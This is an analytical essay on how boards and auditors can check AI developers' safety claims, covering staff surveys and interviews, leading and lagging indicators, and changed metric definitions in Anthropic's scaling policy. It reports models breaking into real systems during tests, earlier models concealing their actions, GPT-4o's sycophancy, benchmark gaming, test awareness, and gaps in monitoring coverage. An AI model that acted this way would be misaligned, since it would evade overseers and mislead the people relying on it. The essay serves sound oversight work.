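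Following up only the worrying answers can skew a result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose two of the other eleven had also misread the question, and would have given a higher figure if someone had explained it. Their mistakes would have stayed in the total because nobody contacted them, while Anthropic corrected the mistakes that made the model look more capable. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but noted that employees may feel more pressed to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. To follow up on specific answers, the people running the survey must have known who gave them.

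The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR classed the wording and the small sample as minor issues. It was more concerned about the coarse answer scale and about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all.

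METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So the rating was probably right, but the survey could easily have produced the same result if the rating had been wrong.

Some of the remedies take little effort. METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, or at least offering an option such as "<1%". It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a clear account of how long each person had used the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a later staff survey, called for a third party to survey or interview employees, managers and leaders. That would be much closer to a skip-level interview, because the company whose rating is in question would no longer collect the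 answers.

### Why sincere answers can mislead

A METR team later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR listed "interviews with relevant staff" among the access that Anthropic had offered. It is unclear from that phrase who decided which staff were relevant.

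The interviews produced explanations as well as opinions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher said coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI the staff now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. An evaluator can check that kind of explanation against headcount records, which METR had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't follow how METR weighed the evidence.

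Informal polls at the company, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, gave a far more dramatic picture. In October, staff answered on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR regarded this as very loose evidence and judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate.

The two figures measure different things. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of twelve. The researcher was twelve times faster at that task, but might never have built the chart without AI, and the chart may hardly have advanced the project. Even when the work matters, an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for computing power.

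Redwood Research offers a rough formula for the second effect. If everyone at a company worked *s* times as fast but had no extra computing power for experiments, research on better algorithms would go about *s*^0.55 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs. By this formula, if everyone worked four times as fast, the research would go about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast, which is less than half the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Redwood is unsure of the exponent.

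People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. They believed it had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

That slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, although both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed many of the tasks where it would have helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that its data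 gave only very weak evidence of how much.

How people answer also depends on the question and on what they have read. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times, but medians of only 1.4 to 2 times when it asked about the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

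Not every large number should be discounted on these grounds. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This argument doesn't depend on how fast people feel they are working, but it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

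For future surveys of this kind, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers before individual contributors. This is compatible with skip-level interviews, because the right person to ask depends on what each person can see. An engineer can see whether a monitor crashed on Tuesday but can hardly see how fast the whole company is progressing. An overseer will therefore learn more by asking staff about events they have witnessed than by asking them to judge the company's safety.

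### Anonymous accounts of employees' doubts

In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources in an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report added that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier AI companies felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

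OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that employees have these doubts.

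Two dozen accounts are enough to establish that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but not how common they are. People choose whether to talk to reporters, and those who are content with their employer's precautions have less reason to do so. The sources were "familiar with the internal debates", but some may not have worked on the models or even at the companies, and readers can't ask them how they know what they reported.

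It is also unclear how much staff and leaders disagreed. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and OpenAI's chief executive had praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. But leaders can voice a worry in public and still approve a release that their staff oppose.

A director who read the report could investigate these claims. The claim about containment concerns particular tests, so the director could ask for their records. To learn whether executives were out of touch, an auditor could choose 20 people who had worked with the unreleased models and ask each one separately to estimate the probability that releasing a named model with its current safeguards would cause serious harm. The executives would answer the same question. If both groups gave similar figures, the complaint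 would look weaker, though the figures might still be alarming. A gap like the one at NASA would give the board good reason to delay the release until someone had explained it.

### What interviews can and cannot catch

Interviews work best against false reports. In the earlier example, a team lead marked monitoring green while knowing that the tool was dropping a tenth of its alerts. The engineers who handle those alerts would probably know too, and the team lead can't easily stop all of them from mentioning it if an auditor interviews each one alone. Managers who expect such interviews may also be less likely to file a false report. The technique fails if staff are afraid to talk, or if the manager has hidden the problem from them.

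Interviews are unlikely to expose a faulty measure that everyone relies on, such as the 99% refusal rate from the leaked test questions. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because a larger sample averages out individual mistakes but not an error everyone shares. Interviews can expose the fault if someone privately distrusts the measure, so asking each interviewee which of the team's numbers they trust least can help.

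An auditor can sometimes find a gap in scope by interviewing people on both sides of an organizational boundary, since several people may each know a harmless-looking part of the problem. For example, before Anthropic's models broke into real systems, an auditor could have asked who checked that the machines were offline, putting the question to an engineer at Anthropic and another at Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. If each had named the other company, the auditor would have had reason to test the connection immediately.

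## Comparing leading indicators with outcomes

Outcomes can contradict a metric that nobody on the team would question in an interview, such as the 99% refusal rate from the leaked test questions. If the model refuses 99% of dangerous questions in tests but users keep getting dangerous answers from it, either the test or the safeguard is faulty.

Here the refusal rate is the leading indicator, and the number of dangerous answers that reached users is the lagging one. An overseer who compares the two doesn't need to know in advance where the fault is.

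### One pair for each safeguard

The best-known version of the method is "dual assurance", which comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), a guide for the chemical industry, describes it as tracking at least one leading and one lagging indicator for every critical safeguard. HSE thought too many companies relied on failure data, and so discovered weak controls only after something had gone wrong. It also observed that chance often decides whether a failure ends in a minor incident or a catastrophe.

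The company first writes down what the safeguard should achieve. For a maintenance programme, this might be that no safety-critical equipment breaks down because of worn parts. The lagging indicator is then the number of such breakdowns. Next, the company identifies which tasks must be done correctly every time and which tend to be done less well over the years. It bases the leading indicator on one of these tasks, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule. Because both indicators are derived from the same outcome, they concern the same hazard. A team that starts from the data it already has can easily end up with two indicators that look good but measure different things.

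Some of HSE's other advice makes problems harder to hide. HSE says that managers, rather than the person responsible for the task, should set the tolerance, the point at which a deviation goes to senior management. It also describes a way of combining results in which a whole site is rated red if any installation on it is red. Suppose an AI developer's biological filter scores every exchange on nine platforms and none on a tenth. Average coverage across the platforms is 90%, which a manager might rate amber. Under the stricter rule the rating is red, and a director will want to know which platform is responsible.

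For that filter, the desired outcome could be that nobody gets serious help with a biological weapon from the company's models by any route. The lagging indicator would be the number of harmful answers that reached a user, based on regularly reading randomly chosen conversations. The leading indicator could be the share of harmless test messages that the filter blocks each day on each platform.

### What the four combinations of colours mean

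With two indicators, each green or red, a board can face four situations.

| Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | The safeguard works, or neither measure captures the fault | Whether the company would have recorded a failure |
| Green | Red | The safeguard runs as designed but doesn't prevent the harm, or the leading indicator measures something else | How the failures got past the safeguard |
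| Red | Green | The leading indicator is too remote from what matters, or the company has been lucky | How often anything has put the safeguard to the test |
| Red | Red | The safeguard has a real fault | Why nobody acted on the leading indicator sooner |

A green leading indicator beside a red lagging one is the pattern most likely to expose a watermelon. When this happens and the leading indicators are closely linked to the safeguard, HSE concludes that the safeguard itself is probably ineffective. For example, inspectors may examine every pump on schedule while the pumps keep failing. The inspection can't detect the kind of wear that breaks them, so doing more inspections wouldn't prevent the failures.

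When the leading indicator is red but the outcome is green, HSE suspects the leading indicator. For example, a site may be tracking how many new staff complete their induction training, when safety depends on whether operators are competent at one particular process. This advice is reasonable where failures are frequent, but where they are rare, luck could well explain the clean record. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in five, and only five people a year make a serious attempt. The chance that the filter stops all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In about one year in three, the board would see a red leading indicator next to a clean record and might wrongly decide that the indicator was too strict.

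### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery had a low personal injury rate. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's reliance on this rate had given a false picture of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

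BP also commissioned an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker. According to *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009), one of the panel's main findings was that companies like BP should not assume that indicators of personal safety also measure process safety. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which a company can reduce with handrails and gloves while its pressure valves corrode. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) likewise warns that the rate of lost-time injuries does not show whether a process safety problem is developing. If a manager compares valve inspections with injuries, the injury rate will probably stay green whatever happens to the valves.

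Hopkins complains that the Baker Panel sometimes confused the distinction between personal and process safety with the distinction between leading and lagging indicators. The panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators of process safety instead of leading ones. But the Chemical Safety Board's findings suggest that BP's worse mistake was to watch the wrong hazard, because lagging indicators of the right one could have warned it. The Board found that the same vent system had been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. A refinery that had tracked those incidents as the outcome for its vent system would have had a red indicator well before 2005.

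Leading measures could mislead too: on the day of the explosion, an instrument showed the liquid level in the tower falling while the tower was overfilling. The panel recommended that BP develop an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety, and referred it to guidance such as HSE's.

### The traffic-light test for banks

Comparing a leading indicator with a well-matched outcome can still mislead when there are few outcomes to count. Banking regulators have calculated how often this happens in a test of the models banks use to estimate trading losses.

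If a bank's one-day value at risk is £10 million at 99% confidence, its model predicts a loss of more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Regulators call each such day an exception, as in the Bahraini rulebook's *CA-9.6 Backtesting*. Value at risk is a leading indicator because the bank calculates it in advance, and the number of exceptions is the matching lagging indicator.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, introduced its framework for the comparison in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current rules are in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. A bank with up to four exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, is in the green zone. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, and ten or more put it in the red. A bad result costs the bank money because the multiplier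 that helps set its required capital rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red.

Suppose the model is accurate and the true daily chance of an exception is 1%. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* days are the exceptions. For no exceptions, this gives 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. For one, it gives 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. Adding the results for zero to four exceptions gives the chance that an accurate model lands in the green zone. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 gives the same chance for a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should.

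| Exceptions in 250 days | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| Chance of green (total before rounding) | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |

A model with a true exception rate of 2%, double the promised rate, has a 44% chance of a green result. The Committee writes that accepting green results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. By its own figures, that holds for a model with a true rate of 4%, which gets a green result only 2.7% of the time, but not for one with a true rate of 2%.

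A green result should only partly reassure a supervisor. Suppose that half of all banks have accurate models and the other half have models with a true rate of 2%. Among the banks with green results, the share with accurate models is 0.892 ÷ (0.892 + 0.439), or 67%. That is higher than the 50% among all banks, but a third of the banks with green results still have inaccurate models.

A stricter limit would reject more accurate models. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more exceptions, only 12% of the models with a 2% rate would pass, but 46% of accurate models would fail. The Committee found no single limit that kept both errors low, so it created an amber zone, where supervisors ask the bank for more information before acting. More data would also help, but collecting 1,000 days of it would take four years, during which the bank might be using a bad model. If up to 14 exceptions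 were allowed over that period, an accurate model would pass about 92% of the time and a model with a 2% rate about 10% of the time.

The Committee also worried that banks could count outcomes in a flattering way. A bank's daily result may include customer fees, which are unrelated to the market risk that the model estimates. If trading positions lose £11 million and fees bring in £2 million, the bank's overall loss is £9 million, and the day no longer counts as an exception. Banks therefore have to run the test on both actual results and hypothetical ones, which assume that the previous day's positions stayed unchanged, and the higher count of exceptions determines the zone.

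The same arithmetic applies to an AI safeguard. Suppose a developer estimates from tests that its filter misses 1% of dangerous requests. After release, reviewers find 250 real dangerous requests and check how many the filter missed. If they accept the 1% estimate when the filter missed four or fewer, a filter that really misses 2% will pass 44% of the time. Reviewers may also struggle to find 250 such requests before the developer replaces the model, and then they have to decide whether the old results still apply to the new one.

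### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had so many users in 2025 that some failures became obvious within days. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published its own account the following week. The automated tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It chose to release the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

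The trial was a poor leading indicator of this hazard because people can like a model that flatters them. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the influence of the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Flattery could therefore have improved both the training ratings and the trial results. As at Texas City, the reassuring number measured something other than the danger, although here it was available before release.

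OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to trying updates early. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. This last change matters most because the next unexpected behaviour may not have a test either.

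In *Performance Indicators*, a paper for a Chemical Safety Board hearing, Whewell (2012) argues that disputes over which indicators are leading and which are lagging often distract from their effect on performance, which depends on how boards and senior managers use them. In April 2025 OpenAI had a warning before a release and overrode it. By August 2026, according to Axios, it was slowing the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, rather than waiting for a lagging indicator to show a problem.

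### Why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". By April, it was describing the overall risk as very low but higher than before. It had seen a model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of that model had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests then prompted Anthropic to change its rating for high-stakes settings to "low" in August.

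The August argument has a mathematical structure, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, sets out and criticises. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

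and the total is the sum of the three. Anthropic concluded that this total was very low, then chose "low" because of increased uncertainty.

Incidents can change such a calculation even if they reveal nothing new about a model's aims. Suppose Anthropic had assumed that its safeguards would prevent 95% of the harm, but they actually prevented 50%. The unprevented share would rise from 5% to 50%, making the risk ten times higher for the same model. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's case rests partly on the claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, yet the company didn't notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search old test runs.

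There is also a reasonable case for the lower rating. It covers catastrophic harm through eight pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. The models that broke into real systems were pursuing the tasks they had been given and caused no catastrophe, so one could argue that the break-ins, like the injuries at Texas City, belong to a different hazard. But the comparison is limited because the same company's monitoring has to catch both. The incidents are at least evidence about the third term in the formula, and Anthropic could have shown how much weaker that term had become. Instead, it changed only the final word, and readers have to guess which part of the argument they should trust less.

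Mowshowitz also finds a simpler reason for the overall "low" rating. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August report is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall rating could not have been "very low".

Before publication, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it to review the draft. According to The Next Web, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. The public list of incidents is therefore a lagging indicator that readers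 know to be incomplete when they compare it with the rating.

METR's review appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and explain that Anthropic engaged them before it announced wider access for independent evaluators. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions. Reviewers who have only a risk report can check whether its claims support the rating and notice an inconsistency like the one Mowshowitz describes. They would need the logs to count the incidents themselves. METR expects different terms for future work.

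### Rare disasters and empty records

AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to plot a trend in them. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second about a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to help a regulator tell the two apart, even though the first is ten times as likely to cause one in any given year.

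Near misses are a partial substitute for data on actual disasters. HSE accepts them as lagging indicators if an important control has failed, even if nobody is hurt and nothing leaks. They are useful to the extent that they have the same causes as the disaster. The earlier vapour releases at Texas City did, unlike the injuries recorded there. An AI model that breaks out of a test environment reveals weaknesses that a more dangerous model could exploit. But a model that was deliberately hiding its aims might produce no near misses until it acted.

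A near-miss count also needs a definition and a denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test, or 21% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%). Anthropic's July search of its own tests found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%. The two rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, but they measure different things. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access and counted any unsanctioned action that affected real people, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins. Both sets of tests also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so neither rate applies directly to ordinary users.

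When outcomes are scarce, assessors have to rely more on leading indicators, and for AI those indicators are also weak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests were saturated. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. So when leading indicators and outcomes are both green, that is weaker evidence of safety at an AI developer than at a chemical plant, where engineers know fairly well how a valve fails.

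The lagging indicator can also be green because nobody recorded the failures, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers' logging was off. Partial monitoring has a similar effect. Anthropic's monitoring covers about 0.2% of the kind of internal traffic in which its cybersecurity incidents occurred. If this sample is random, it has a 1 in 500 chance of including any single incident, and about 350 incidents would have to occur for it to have an even chance of including at least one.

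A board can estimate how many incidents its monitoring misses by planting fake ones. Suppose an auditor stages 20 harmless fake incidents across the company's platforms without telling the monitoring team, and the team records 12 of them, or about 60%. If the team also recorded six real incidents over the same period, the true number was probably nearer ten. If it recorded none of the 20, its count of real incidents is useless, even if that count has been zero for years. Real incidents may be harder to spot than fake ones, particularly if a model is trying to hide them, so the auditor should treat the estimate of ten as a minimum.

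## Checking whether the definition of a metric has changed

If a monitoring team stops counting incidents on one platform, its incident count can fall without anything becoming safer. The dashboard row is still called "incidents" and is still green, and a director who compares this quarter with the last one sees an improvement.

A team can change a metric's definition in four ways. It might alter the formula, for example by reporting the average across platforms instead of the worst platform's result. It might change the population, meaning the traffic, users or models that the metric covers. It might move the limit at which green turns to amber, as the Victorian government does when it approves a bigger budget for a project. Or it might exclude some failures from the count, such as those that staff consider ambiguous. Any of these changes can have a good reason, but the overseer needs to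 find out whether one happened and how much of the improvement it explains.

### Running the old and new definitions side by side

Suppose an AI developer sends 10,000 dangerous test requests a month through its filter, 8,000 of them typed into the chat window and 2,000 hidden in uploaded files. The miss rate is the share that gets through, and the safeguard is rated green while that rate stays below 4%. In March the team removes uploaded files from the metric, explaining that another team now handles them.

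| Month | Missed in chat | Missed in files | Old definition | New definition | Shown on dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 160 | 200 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| February | 160 | 230 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| March | 160 | 260 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| April | 160 | 290 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The filter missed as many chat requests in March as in February, and more of the files, but the dashboard shows the miss rate roughly halving. Under the old definition, the metric would have turned amber in March.

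To catch a changed definition, a reviewer first needs a dated copy of each definition that records who approved it, what counts as a miss, which traffic the metric covers, what the team excludes and where the limit is. If nobody kept one, the reviewer can often reconstruct it from footnotes in old board papers or from earlier versions of the code that calculates the figure.

The developer should then report both figures for an overlap period. Demos, a US think tank, describes several months of this as best practice for banks' risk models. With both figures, anyone can split the reported change into two parts:

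reported change = change under the old definition + effect of the new definition

For March, that is (4.2 − 3.9) + (2.0 − 4.2), or 0.3 − 2.2 = −1.9 percentage points. The filter got slightly worse, and the new definition produced the whole improvement.

The developer should also restate past figures under the new definition. In this example, doing so turns the sudden drop into a flat line at 2.0%. Restating is possible only if the raw results still exist, and the overlap works only if staff keep testing the dropped category, uploaded files, until it ends.

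Finally, the reviewer compares the date of the change with how close the metric was to its limit. In February the rate was 0.1 points below the limit and rising by 0.3 points a month, so the change came just in time to prevent an amber rating. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because the other team may really have taken over the files in March. If it did, that team should now be reporting its own miss rate, which would be 13%. If the dashboard has no row for that rate, it now has a gap in scope.

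### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built positions so large that the trader who ran them, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale.

The office tracked its risk partly through value at risk, a model's estimate of possible trading losses. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case, the office exceeded its limit on four days in a row in January 2012. On 30 January it switched models, and its reported value at risk immediately appeared to fall by half.

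The office had an argument for the change, since its analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated risk. But the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) criticized the office for having "hurriedly adopted" the new model while in breach of its limits (quoted in Common Dreams, 2013). The subcommittee's staff also found that the bank largely ignored the portfolio's many breaches, or ended them by raising the limit.

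Senior approval did not protect the bank. Steve Allen, a former head of risk methodology there, said in Treasury & Risk (2012) that a change with such a large effect would need agreement at the top of risk management. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports that approval went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. An executive who is told only that a better model is ready has little reason to reject it.

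The bank's model reviewers were better placed to notice the problem. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers had not compared the new model's results with the old one's, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. If they had, someone would have had to explain why the figure had halved.

Part of the explanation was an arithmetic error. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the designer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, dividing the change of 4 by the average, 102, gives 3.9%, while dividing by the sum, 204, gives 2.0%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.

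According to Demos, the traders used the room the new model gave them to enlarge their bet. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Investors then learned of a difference that the bank could have found in January by running both models.

Overseers had other clues. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* reports that by 17 April the office had been over another risk limit for 71 days and was exceeding it by 1,074%. When one risk measure improves sharply while another deteriorates, a reviewer should check whether someone has redefined the first. The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received reports of hundreds of breaches. According to Mother Jones, the agency's officials told the Senate they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered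 riskier. One of them agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

JPMorgan kept changing its models after withdrawing the faulty one. Four months later, a revision lowered value at risk for the whole bank by 20%, according to Insider Monkey. A report carried by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, describes a later change to the formula for the same credit derivatives, at least the fourth since January 2012. This time the bank disclosed the effect, calling it "insignificant". That was an improvement, but the bank was describing averages for much larger portfolios, which could hide even a big change to one set of trades.

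### Anthropic's weapons threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The company publishes the old versions with their dates and a log of the reasons for changes, so outsiders can compare the definitions.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI systems able to "significantly help threat actors" make and use such weapons. The weapons also had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19.

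On 26 May Anthropic replaced this wording. The new threshold, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps, covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to manage the whole process, from design to dissemination, without one of the perhaps few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

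According to The Next Web, the company disclosed in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the February version, though this isn't certain because the old wording also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A footnote to the new version requires consequences "comparable to or worse than" the pandemic's. So the revision increased how much a model must help but reduced how much damage the weapon must be able to do. Critics have concentrated on the first change, but a full comparison has to include both.

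### Anthropic's research threshold

The threshold for automated research, which is meant to warn of AI-accelerated progress, has changed more often.

| Effective date | What would meet the threshold | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | AI can "fully automate entry-level AI research work" | To separate this from a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| 24 February 2026 | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
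| 2 April 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant AI contributions, or AI can replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost | Readers could not tell whether the February wording referred to progress or to researchers' productivity |
| 8 July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI contributions | Steady or slowing progress should not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

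The February rewrite was awkwardly timed. It removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic announced, on 10 February, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". In the company's favour, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered some of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

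Anthropic said on its website that the April edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. It disclosed slightly more in the policy's changelog, where it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold that bring it closer to the original intent. A footnote defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

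The July edit could reverse the conclusion drawn from the same facts. Suppose a company's models are gaining 12 points a year on some index of capability. Without AI's help they would now gain 6, because other sources of progress are running out, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was 10. The company meets the threshold under the April wording, because 12 is twice 6, but not under the July wording, which requires twice the earlier rate, or 20. Anthropic also now requires that continuing the trend seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

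Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Raising that threshold can therefore delay when outsiders must see the full report.

### The November 2026 filing

Four months after the July edit, Anthropic declared in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) traced the change in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* by comparing three versions.

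On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It still said that none of its current models had crossed it. On 10 November it deleted that sentence and wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

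Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 a day before the last filing. In it, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the pace of the company's research. Since April, the definition has covered a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

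A board has more time to act on an expected doubling than on one it discovers in old data, but an expected doubling is harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. It is unclear whether the determination makes external review mandatory, because the policy ties that obligation to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named one.

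Anthropic may revise the policy again. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the filing of 2 November, quotes the company as considering a change to ensure that humans stay in control of frontier model development, which could make the policy stricter. To check, a reader would need to compare the definition of the threshold and what the company must do at that threshold, before and after the revision.

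### A category that OpenAI removed

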